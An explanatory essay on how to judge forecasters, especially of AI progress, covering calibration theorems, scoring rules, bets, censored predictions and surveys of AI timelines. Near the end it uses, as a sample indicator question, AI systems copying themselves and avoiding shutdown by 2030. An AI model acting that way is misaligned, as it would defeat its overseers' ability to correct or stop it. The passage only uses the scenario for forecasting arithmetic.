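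Making the prediction first can also have a disadvantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that someone who has already published a hypothesis has a motive to fake data in its favour, whereas someone who builds a hypothesis around existing data had no such motive when collecting them. Forecasters can rarely fake an outcome, but they often judge for themselves whether it fits the forecast. Amodei, for example, had publicly committed himself to his forecast about code before he said that it had come true.

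### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Maher's guesser has no strategy. A clever forecaster who knows how the test works can do much better without knowing anything about the subject, and economists have proved a series of theorems about how much better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of rain every day, and a tester checks only whether the forecasts are calibrated. An opponent who controls the weather and hears each forecast first can make the forecaster fail badly by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

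Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. This holds even if an opponent who knows the method and the odds of each forecast chooses the weather, as long as the opponent must choose before seeing which forecast comes up.

A simpler version that Foster published later shows how this is possible. The forecaster chooses from a fixed list of numbers, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often it has rained after each. If one of them has been about right so far, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low, there must be a number that has been too low right below one that has been too high. Say these are 40% and 50%. The forecaster picks one of them at random. Rain would make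 the 40% record worse and the 50% record better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains. A finer list makes the remaining error smaller.

This forecaster knows nothing about weather and does not even need to know in advance how often it rains.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to a very wide class of tests in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003).

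1. Take any test that ends after a fixed number of days and passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities at least 95% of the time, whatever process produces the weather.
2. Treat the test as a game between a forecaster who wants to pass and an opponent who chooses the weather, possibly at random, to make the forecaster fail.
3. If the forecaster knew which process the opponent was using, stating its probabilities would be enough to pass 95% of the time. So the forecaster has a good reply to every process.
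4. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, the forecaster then has a single randomised strategy that does essentially as well against every process, without knowing which one it faces.

The forecaster therefore needs to understand only the test. Sandroni's theorem covers only tests that an honest expert who knows the true odds can be expected to pass. A test that demanded 99 correct calls, as in Maher's example, falls outside the theorem. No guesser could realistically pass it, but neither could an honest expert who knows that the coin is fair and says 50% each time.

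Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, applied this reasoning to Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable. A tester pays an expert for a theory on condition that it is falsifiable, and the expert suffers a penalty if the data falsify it. They showed that if an informed expert would accept these terms, an uninformed one can accept them too. For example, a theory that rules out just one particular sequence of 20 wet and dry days is falsifiable, because that sequence could occur. But there are 1,048,576 such sequences, so an ignorant expert who picks the excluded one at random runs less than a one-in-a-million risk of falsification, whatever the weather turns out to be. The two economists also found a contract, based on a broader idea of refutation, that can separate informed from uninformed experts, so not every way of paying for theories fails as Popper's criterion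 does.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The tester looks at one forecaster alone and must be fair to experts whatever process produces the weather. A tester who knows enough about the weather to rule out many processes may be able to design a better test. The forecaster knows the test in advance, can randomise forecasts and has unlimited computing power. Foster and Vohra's forecaster also learns each day's weather before forecasting the next, which someone making one forecast about an event twenty years away can't do. *Falsifiability* is closer to that situation, because its expert hands over a complete theory at the start. Its lesson for the listener is to ask how likely a forecast was to fail, because the mere possibility of being proved wrong is too low a standard.

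### Testing two experts against each other

The results change when the tester has two forecasters to compare. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, assume that one of two experts knows the true probabilities. The tester asks which expert gave the higher probability to what happened, multiplying the probabilities day by day. Suppose one expert says 50% every day, while the other says 90% on some days and 10% on the rest. If the second expert leans the right way on nine days out of ten, the likelihood ratio in that expert's favour is

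$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.5^{10}} \approx 40.$$

Al-Najjar and Weinstein proved that a test of this type identifies the informed expert within a fixed time, at any chosen level of confidence, unless the other expert's forecasts are close to the truth almost every day. An ignorant expert can no longer rely on a strategy that merely passes the test, because the rival's forecasts contain real information.

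*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, 2008) presents a test that checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. If it rains on half of all days, an expert who always says 50% looks perfectly calibrated when tested alone. But if it rains on 90% of the days when a second expert says 90%, the first expert fails. Someone who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass, whatever the others say. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside such a person fails unless the process generating the outcomes belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense.

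This gives a formal reason to compare Ann with Ben instead of judging each alone. The comparison requires precise predictions, so it can't include Cy, who offers no probabilities to multiply. But both tests still need many outcomes. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test also assumes that one expert is informed. If neither is, it may favour whichever was less wrong.

### Do precise numbers come from skilled forecasters?

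The best evidence about precision comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 of its forecasts, by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics, and made them less precise. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal ranges and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range. Two ranges correspond roughly to "likely" and "unlikely", and three to low, medium and high confidence. Intelligence agencies' standard lists of phrases allow about seven.

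If the finer distinctions had been meaningless, rounding them away would have done no harm. It usually did. The median increases in Brier score, where an increase means a loss of accuracy, were:

| Forecasters | Seven ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

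Only the 0.2% effect was too small to distinguish from no effect. Rounding hurt the superforecasters most, partly because they had little error before it. If someone says 98% and the event happens, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83%, the midpoint of the top third, raises the score to about 0.028.

This shows that precise numbers from good forecasters contain information, but not that someone who gives a precise number is likely to be a good forecaster. Everyone in the tournament had to give numbers, including the untrained people whose fine distinctions were least informative, so Friedman and colleagues could not compare people who volunteer a probability with people who avoid one. The researchers also point out that the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, so the data do not cover forecasts made several years ahead.

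Precision also matters only up to a point. Saying 70% when the true probability is 72% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, too little to detect in a realistic number of questions. A forecaster who says 72.4% deserves no more credit than one who says "about 70%", but both have told the listener much more than one who says "probably".

As with the fifty banks, naming an exact month raises trust only if the listener has some independent reason to favour that month.

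### Confidence and hedging

Listeners may respond more to how sure a forecaster sounds than to what the forecaster has committed to. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested whether confidence always makes an adviser more credible or backfires once people find out that the adviser was wrong. Their first study supported the second view. Confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who were inaccurate ended up with low credibility.

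But that correction depended on feedback. Sah and colleagues found that participants went back to relying on confidence when they could not find out how accurate an adviser was, or could do so only at a cost. Nobody can get that feedback on an unresolved prediction, so confidence is likely to have most influence when nobody can tell whether it is justified. Advisers who know little also have a reason to sound sure, because they would otherwise have to say "I don't know" more often, and listeners may take the phrase as a sign of incompetence.

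Collins and Hahn (2020), in *We might be wrong, but we think that hedging doesn't protect your reputation*, tested whether hedges such as "I suspect that" or "I might be wrong, but I think" reduce the loss of trust that follows an improbable claim. They reused the before-and-after reliability ratings from the experiments by Collins and colleagues, along with the nurse who recommends valium for a cough and four other speakers, including a journalist with a good record who backs a horse against a rival that usually beats it.

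Across the first four experiments, 223 people read flat assertions and 220 read hedged ones. Trust fell clearly in both groups in every experiment, which strengthens the evidence that improbable claims damage trust. The earlier study with the same nurse had left that uncertain. But hedging made no reliable difference. The results were 6 to 12 times as probable if hedging had no effect as if it had one, depending on how large an effect Collins and Hahn assumed was plausible beforehand. Participants noticed the hedges. In the last two of these experiments, they rated the strength of the hedged claims at about 5 out of 10 and the flat ones at about 8. Two further experiments, which included a case where people learned the outcome, also found no clear evidence that hedging protects trust.

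A listener who scored forecasts would penalize a hedged claim less than a flat assertion. Collins and Hahn suggest that such hedges mean something like a 60% chance. If the listener is right to give a claim a 10% chance, flatly asserting it adds 0.81 to the expected Brier score, while saying 60% adds only 0.25. The participants apparently ignored this difference. The experiments used verbal hedges, though, so they do not show whether a forecaster who said "60%" would lose as much trust as one who was certain. They do suggest that vague caution serves a forecaster poorly, because the forecaster still loses trust and has made the claim harder to check.

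### What a bet shows before it is settled

A forecaster can back a prediction with more than words by betting money on it. A bet also requires two people who disagree to write down what would prove each of them wrong. But someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect after winning, so the other person has to pay them in advance.

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan announced a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky fears that a badly designed AI system will soon destroy humanity, and Caplan finds the idea fanciful. Caplan paid $100 at once. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. The terms clearly cover the most likely outcome, which is that biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface and Caplan wins.

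Let $p$ be the probability that AI ends the world in time, and $r$ the yearly return on money after inflation. Yudkowsky breaks even if the $100 he received equals what he expects to repay, valued at the start of the thirteen years:

$$100 = (1-p)\,\frac{200}{(1+r)^{13}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - \frac{(1+r)^{13}}{2}.$$

With no discounting, $p$ is 50%. At a real return of 3% a year, $(1.03)^{13}$ is about 1.47 and $p$ falls to about 27%. At 5.5% it is zero, because $100 invested at that rate would double in 13 years. Caplan notes this and says he sees the bet mainly as one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%. A person who would otherwise borrow at 6% above inflation should take Yudkowsky's side even if they think the world is perfectly safe.

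So Yudkowsky's acceptance could show at most that he put the risk above roughly 27%, and only if he cared about just the money and could earn 3% a year. But he had another motive, perhaps a joking one. Caplan claimed a perfect record in public betting when they made the bet, and according to the terms, Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets to save the world. The bet shows only that Caplan put the risk below about 27%, which was obvious from what he had already said. The stakes were also tiny. At 3% a year, a promise to pay $200 in thirteen years was worth about $136 in 2017, so Yudkowsky stood to lose about $36.

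*Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a second bet that Caplan later made on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and owes $500 in 2030 if the world hasn't ended. A bet that starts later reveals more about the pessimist's beliefs, because the pessimist has less time to earn a return on the money. With seven years left and a 3% return, the break-even risk is about 39%, compared with 27% for the first bet.

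The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a different sort of bet at the end of 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage breaks even at a 20/22, or 91%, chance of winning. Accepting these odds therefore suggests that he was very confident, provided that he minds losing the money. It suggests much less about Marcus's confidence, since anyone who put Brundage's chance below 91%, including many people who expect rapid progress, should have been glad to take Marcus's side.

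As of October 2026, the bet has almost fifteen months left to run. The ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and translating written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. The three that are much harder to do or to judge are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. Brundage loses if AI fails at those three, even if it does the other seven perfectly. Progress on the hardest tasks is therefore a better guide to how the bet is going than the number of tasks AI can already do.

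Waiting reduces the cost of being wrong. Caplan has also bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on whether AI will transform the world economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he explains that the bet runs for twenty years and that the loser's payment will rise with inflation. At a 3% real return, the loser could cover each dollar owed by investing only 55 cents today. Both sides get the publicity immediately. For a well-known forecaster, that attention may be worth more than the stake, which would make the bet worth offering even if they expected to lose.

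A large stake is better evidence than a small one, but it mainly shows sincerity. Suppose that 30% of the people making a claim are informed, 40% are sincere but uninformed, and 30% don't believe what they are saying. If half of each of the first two groups would bet a substantial sum on the claim, but only a tenth of the third group would, then an offer to bet raises the probability that a person is informed from 30% to 39%. If the sum is so small that the insincere would bet just as readily, the probability stays at 30%. No stake, however large, can distinguish the informed from the sincere but uninformed if both are equally willing to bet.

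## What does it show that the event has not happened yet?

Suppose a year passes without the event that Ann, Ben and Cy are forecasting. This doesn't prove any of them wrong, but it slightly favours Ben's forecast over Ann's, because Ann gave the event a higher chance of happening that year. A forecast that spreads probability over dates gives each day some chance of the event, so each day without the event is a small test of it.

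Survival probabilities measure how much. Let $S_A(t)$ be the chance Ann gave to the event not having happened by time $t$, and $S_B(t)$ the chance Ben gave. If it hasn't happened by then, the likelihood ratio is one survival probability divided by the other:

$$\text{new odds on Ann} = \text{old odds on Ann} \times \frac{S_A(t)}{S_B(t)}.$$

Trust in Ann here means the probability that her distribution is the right one, assuming that either hers or Ben's is.

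Ann and Ben gave only one number each, so the listener has to fill in the rest. The simplest assumption is that each expects the same risk every year, about 15.9% for Ann and 3.4% for Ben. Ann's survival probability then halves every four years and Ben's every twenty, so the ratio is

$$\frac{2^{-t/4}}{2^{-t/20}} = 2^{-t/5}.$$

The odds on Ann halve every five years. A single day lowers them by about 0.04%.

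| Years without the event | Ann's survival probability | Ben's survival probability | Trust in Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

Ann gave a 50% chance that four years would pass without the event. Now that they have, a listener who started out undecided should still give her a better than one in three chance of being the right guide, though many people would say she had been wrong.

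If the event happens, the odds on Ann are also multiplied by the ratio of the risk she gave to that moment to the risk Ben gave, which is always 5. Suppose the event comes at year 4. The wait has multiplied the odds on Ann by 0.57 and its arrival multiplies them by 5, for a combined factor of 2.87, so trust in her rises from 0.36 to 0.74.

Trust in Ann therefore falls slowly during the wait and jumps if the event happens. Both forecasters thought the event very unlikely on any given day, so a day without it is only slight evidence against Ann. Its arrival would surprise them both, but Ben much more. After about 11.6 years, the slow fall has cancelled the whole factor of five that the jump would add, so if the event comes later than that, trust in Ann ends up lower than it began.

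### The shape of the distribution

Ann may not have meant a constant risk. Here are three distributions that all give the event a 50% chance within four years, with the resulting trust in Ann if Ben's risk stays constant:

| Ann's distribution | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same risk every year | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Spread evenly over eight years | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
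| Half spread evenly over four years, half on "never" | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The rows agree at year 4 because that is the only date for which Ann gave a number. The even spread implies that the event was certain within eight years, so a ninth year without it refutes her completely. The last row might describe someone who thinks that current methods will either work soon or turn out to be a dead end. Trust in that version of Ann recovers after year 4, because she no longer expected the event and Ben still did. By year 20, trust in the two is equal again, because each had given a 50% chance that the event would not have happened by then.

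A period without the event can even raise trust in the forecaster who gave the earlier date. If Ann thought the event could not happen in the first three years, two years without it would raise trust in her slightly, to 0.52.

A listener who wants to learn from the wait should therefore ask for several dates, such as those by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The listener should also write the answers down, because a forecaster who later changes the dates is making a second forecast, and the first still counts. Ben would gain on Ann every year even if the event were impossible, so gaining on her doesn't make him right.

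### Why Cy loses nothing, and the hope function

Cy never named a date and gave no survival probability to put into the ratio, so it is better to leave Cy out of the comparison. If we used a probability of 1, Cy would gain on both of the others every year and be ahead of Ben by 2 to 1 after twenty years, and Cy shouldn't earn trust by saying less and waiting.

Waiting can still make Cy's claim less believable if the listener has some idea of when the event would happen, assuming it happens at all. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) studies this kind of reasoning with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one by one and has found nothing so far. The problem is to work out the chance that the letter is in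 the desk at all and the chance that it is in the next drawer.

Let $L_0$ be the starting probability that the letter is in the desk, $n$ the number of drawers and $i$ the number already searched. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{in the desk}) = \frac{L_0(n-i)}{n - iL_0}, \qquad P(\text{in the next drawer}) = \frac{L_0}{n - iL_0}.$$

The probability that the item is in one of the drawers falls from 80% to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. The probability that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17% and then to 33%. To see why, we can picture ten equally likely places, eight drawers and two spots elsewhere. Each empty drawer removes one place, so the two spots elsewhere and each unopened drawer all become a larger share of the places left.

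The same arithmetic applies to Cy. Suppose a listener gives Cy's claim an 80% chance of being true and thinks that, if it is, the event is equally likely to come in any of the next eight five-year periods. If twenty years pass without the event, the listener should be less confident that it will ever happen (67%, down from 80%) but should think it more likely to happen within the next five years (17%, up from 10%). So people can reasonably lose faith in a prediction while becoming more nervous that it will soon come true.

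Few people work this out unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of the desk problem and an equivalent problem about waiting for a late-night bus that may have stopped running. Only 12 saw that the long-run chance falls while the short-run chance rises, and nobody got a full set of numbers right. In about two-thirds of answers, students held one of the two chances constant. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one of them wrote. Many students seem to have treated the probability as a property of the desk, when it describes what the searcher knows.

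Showing the two other places as a pair of locked drawers helped a good deal. In a survey of 109 students in Jerusalem, 56% of answers to this version were correct. But none of those students then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure and more closely resembles waiting for a forecast to come true.

The rising short-run chance depends on the event having a last possible date. Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random every time. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen only to 61%, but the chance of finding it on the next try has also fallen, from 10% to under 8%. The chance falls in the same way when the yearly risk is constant. A listener undecided between Ann and Ben should start with a 9.7% chance of the event in the coming year and, after eight years without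 it, lower the chance for the next year to 6.5%.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), quoted in the online edition of the hope-function chapter, used a similar model for AI. They imagined tossing a coin every year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early landmark of AI research, to decide whether human-level AI would arrive that year. If the coin came up "AI" 10% of the time, the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%. If it came up "AI" 1% of the time, such a wait would be unremarkable. The wait is therefore strong evidence against a very high yearly chance of AI, but it hardly helps distinguish an expected delay of 200 years from one of two million. They called this a toy model and noted that a different starting year would change the result.

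### Scoring a forecast before its final date

A distribution over dates can also be turned into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the event will happen by the end of year 1, year 2, and so on. With constant risks, Ann's answers for the first four years are 16%, 29%, 41% and 50%, and Ben's are 3%, 7%, 10% and 13%. If the event doesn't happen in that time, Ann's average Brier score is 0.131 and Ben's is 0.008. If it happens during year 3, the last two questions resolve yes, and the averages are 0.179 for Ann and 0.394 for Ben.

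Each forecaster's four results all depend on one event. If it hasn't happened by year 4, it can't have happened by year 1, 2 or 3 either, and if it happens in year 3, the answer for year 4 is already settled. Asking about monthly dates would give 48 scores but no more evidence. Each question needs to cover a new stretch of time. For example, one question could be whether the event will happen in year 2, given that it didn't happen in year 1. If the event hasn't happened before a given year, Ann gives that year an 84% chance of passing without it. Multiplying the chances for all four years gives 50%, her survival probability. With these questions, splitting the time into shorter periods doesn't count the same evidence twice.

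Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* treats time similarly. It describes a year-long question as if each day, or even each second, were a separate question, and says the weight of each day must not depend on when the question resolves. Its example is whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the resolution, forecasters could start near 100%, collect a high score if a landing came early, and lower their forecasts later if it didn't. So when a question resolves early, Metaculus gives everyone a score of zero for the remaining days and includes those days in the average. As a result, a forecaster who was right can end up with a small score.

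Statisticians call an outcome right-censored when it lies beyond the period they can observe. A medical trial might end after five years with half of its patients still alive. Nobody knows how long those patients will live, but leaving them out would make the disease look far deadlier than it is, because everyone remaining in the data would have died within five years. Statisticians therefore keep them in and use the fact that they survived at least that long. To assess a model's predictions, they use its probability density $f(t)$ for a patient who died at time $t$, and its probability $S(c)$ of surviving longer than $c$ for a patient still alive at time $c$.

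The same rule can score a forecast at any time, using natural logarithms:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \log f(t) & \text{if the event happened at time } t,\\ \log S(c) & \text{if it has not happened by time } c.\end{cases}$$

Higher scores are better. After four years without the event, Ann scores −0.69 and Ben −0.14. If the event instead happens at year 4, Ann scores −2.45 and Ben −3.50. The gap between their scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so this method and the trust calculation always agree.

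Metaculus does something close to this with questions that ask for a date. Forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates and can put some beyond its upper end. If the event happens within the range, Metaculus scores each forecaster on the density they gave to the actual date, after adding a small uniform amount to prevent extreme scores. If the answer falls past the upper end, Metaculus scores them on the total probability they put there, as though the question had been whether the event would happen after the range ended. This rule handles censoring properly, but forecasters could wait most of a century for a score on a question whose range runs to 2100.

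### Which predictions fail first

Public tallies usually leave out unresolved predictions, which has the same effect as leaving surviving patients out of a study of survival times. For example, AGI has not arrived, so everyone who said it would come by a date now past was wrong. Predictions that it wouldn't come for decades are still unresolved, and can be proved wrong only if it arrives sooner. Until AGI arrives, almost everyone with a settled prediction will have expected it too soon, even if their probabilities were reasonable.

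With many separate events, the bias can go the other way. Suppose a hundred forecasters each say that some event will happen within four years, a hundred others each say that some different event won't happen within twenty, and half of each group will eventually be right. After four years, the first group has 50 hits and 50 misses. If the yearly risks are constant, the second group has about 13 misses and no hits, because such a claim can't succeed until the twenty years are up. Counting only settled claims would make the second group look always wrong.

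AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows how selection works in practice. It collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By its 4 September issue, it had settled five of eleven, with one hit and four misses. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and Amodei's forecast about code. All five settled predictions were that something would happen by 2021 or 2025. The open ones include the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of current methods, that human-level AI is a decade away. The 20% success rate describes five famous claims with short deadlines, so it can't show whether LeCun is a better forecaster than the people who missed.

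The only hit came from a bet between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI Forecast Ledger credits Yudkowsky with a success but lists no miss for Christiano. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, describes the same problem in an older collection. That collection recorded Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction, but not Mitchell Kapor's bet that none would. The paper adds that people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI before then will mention it and the rest may not. The paper very roughly estimates that such effects make the dates in public statements less than a decade too early on average,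 compared with surveys.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) has two categories, "Closed (falsified)" and "Open". It has no category for predictions that came true, so every closed prediction in it would be a failure however good AI forecasters were.

The Archive also treats probabilistic forecasts as definite predictions. I. J. Good said in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and the Archive lists this as falsified. If Good meant 60%, he gave a 40% chance to what happened. Compared with a rival who gave it 90%, the likelihood ratio is 2.25 in the rival's favor, which is real evidence against Good but far from a refutation. The Archive similarly files Yudkowsky's 2001 guess of "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010" under 2010, which removes ten years of its range, though the guess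 failed in any case.

The rules of some scorecards contain this bias. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* says it does not penalise people for "cautious underestimates", where they predicted that something wouldn't happen and it did, unless they were clearly wrong about the direction, so a sceptic can gain credit for correct predictions while losing little for most wrong ones.

Giving every forecast the same short deadline avoids most of this. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following twelve months and grades them a year later. It counts 33 of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Grading itself is a weakness, but its bold and cautious forecasts come due together. However, the record covers nothing more than a year ahead. Long-range records are scarce even on large platforms. According to a comment on *exploring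 metaculus community predictions*, Metaculus then had only eight questions on which anyone could score the forecasts made five years before resolution.

### Always twenty years away

AI forecasters have a reputation for always predicting that human-level AI is about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We’re Predicting AI*, using 95 predictions going back to the 1950s, each reduced to a single date. They found that 21 of 62 predictions by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the old ones. They found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell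 within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the two researchers had misread a column in their spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both the "expert" and "non-expert" groups. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found large differences by profession among predictions made since 2000. The median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside AI and futurism.

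The preference for middling distances partly remained after the correction. Armstrong reanalysed the data and found that 36% of all predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% for predictions by AGI researchers and 27% for those by other AI researchers.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a separate flaw in the argument from failed predictions, which is a selection effect: short predictions fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two-thirds of the twenty-year ones and one-third of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions average less than 17 years, while the full set averages 20. So if failed predictions look just like the full set, the newer predictions must differ from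 the older ones.

AI Impacts also compared old and new predictions directly. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions, which is some evidence that forecasters were not responding to events. The six from before 1980 were all more optimistic than the overall median of thirty years, but that is a very small sample, and an early survey of 63 researchers had a median of fifty years.

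A forecaster can keep predicting an event the same number of years away without being inconsistent. Someone who believes in a constant yearly risk, as Ben does in the example, should say "50% within twenty years" today and the same in ten years if nothing has happened. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable distributions look the same after time has passed. A listener who is unsure about the risk should push the date back even faster. Someone undecided between Ann and Ben starts with a 50% chance of the event within about 8 years. After eight years without it, they have shifted towards Ben, and reaching 50% takes another 13. A forecaster who originally named a narrow range of dates can't use this defence, because that forecast has failed.

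More recent forecasts have put the event fewer years away. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the results of four AI Impacts surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024, so the predicted wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Individual forecasters can also keep the same date as it approaches. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 2027 as his median year for AGI in both December 2022 and January 2025.

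The survey dates should be treated with caution. In the latest round, only about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and a question about automating every occupation produced a date of 2098 instead of 2042. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. But these problems affected earlier rounds too, so they don't easily explain a shift of 19 years. The passing of time doesn't easily explain it either, since eight years without the event should, if anything, have made the date later. The researchers were most plausibly responding to what AI systems had learned to do in the meantime.

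## Can early indicators stand in for the final outcome?

The surveyed researchers probably brought their dates forward because AI systems had reached earlier milestones. A listener can also judge forecasters by milestones that serve as early indicators, which are observable events, due before the final outcome, that rival forecasters gave different probabilities beforehand.

Suppose Ann gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving within two years, and Ben gives it 15%. If it arrives, the odds favoring Ann over Ben are multiplied by 0.60/0.15, or 4. If it doesn't, they are multiplied by 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47. A listener who began with 50% trust in Ann would therefore move to 80% if the milestone arrived and 32% if it didn't. Under the constant risks assumed earlier, two years without the final event would have lowered that trust only to 43%. If Ann and Ben had both given the milestone a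 60% chance, its arrival would have left the odds unchanged, however impressive it was.

The milestone and the wait are both evidence, and their ratios can be multiplied if, on each forecaster's view, the milestone has no bearing on when the event will happen. But people usually pick a milestone because it lies on the way to the event. Suppose the event can't happen without it. If the milestone hasn't arrived after two years, the event can't have happened either, so the listener learns nothing more from the wait and the correct factor is 0.47. Multiplying by another 0.76 for the two years would count the same evidence twice and lower trust in Ann to 26% instead of 32%.

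If the milestone has arrived but the event hasn't, the second ratio must take the milestone as given:

$$\frac{P(\text{milestone}\mid \text{Ann})}{P(\text{milestone}\mid \text{Ben})} \times \frac{P(\text{no event}\mid \text{milestone, Ann})}{P(\text{no event}\mid \text{milestone, Ben})}.$$

Ann gave the event a 29% chance within two years, all of it inside the 60% she gave the milestone. So once the milestone has arrived, her forecast implies a 51% chance that the event has not happened yet, and Ben's implies 55%. The combined factor is 4 × 0.51/0.55, or 3.7, and trust in Ann rises to 79%. The shortcut would have given a factor of 3.0 and trust of 75%. Milestones can also depend on each other. If one test score almost always follows another, seeing both is little more evidence than seeing the first.

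### Questions that might change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a search for early indicators in a real dispute. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were "concerned" experts. The other eleven were "sceptics" from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and met in pairs by video. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take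 the risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

The participants' main task was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and asked for more careful forecasts on four. For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers worked out the chance of catastrophe if it didn't.

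They ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the final outcome. Uncertainty about an event with probability $p$ is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. If $U$ is the catastrophe and $C$ is the indicator, the value of knowing $C$ is

$$H(P(U)) - P(C)\,H(P(U \mid C)) - P(\text{not } C)\,H(P(U \mid \text{not } C)).$$

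Consider a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. That person would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 28% if this happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. On average, learning the answer would remove only about 2% of the person's uncertainty, though these changes look substantial. The question was still about as informative as those the concerned group ranked highly.
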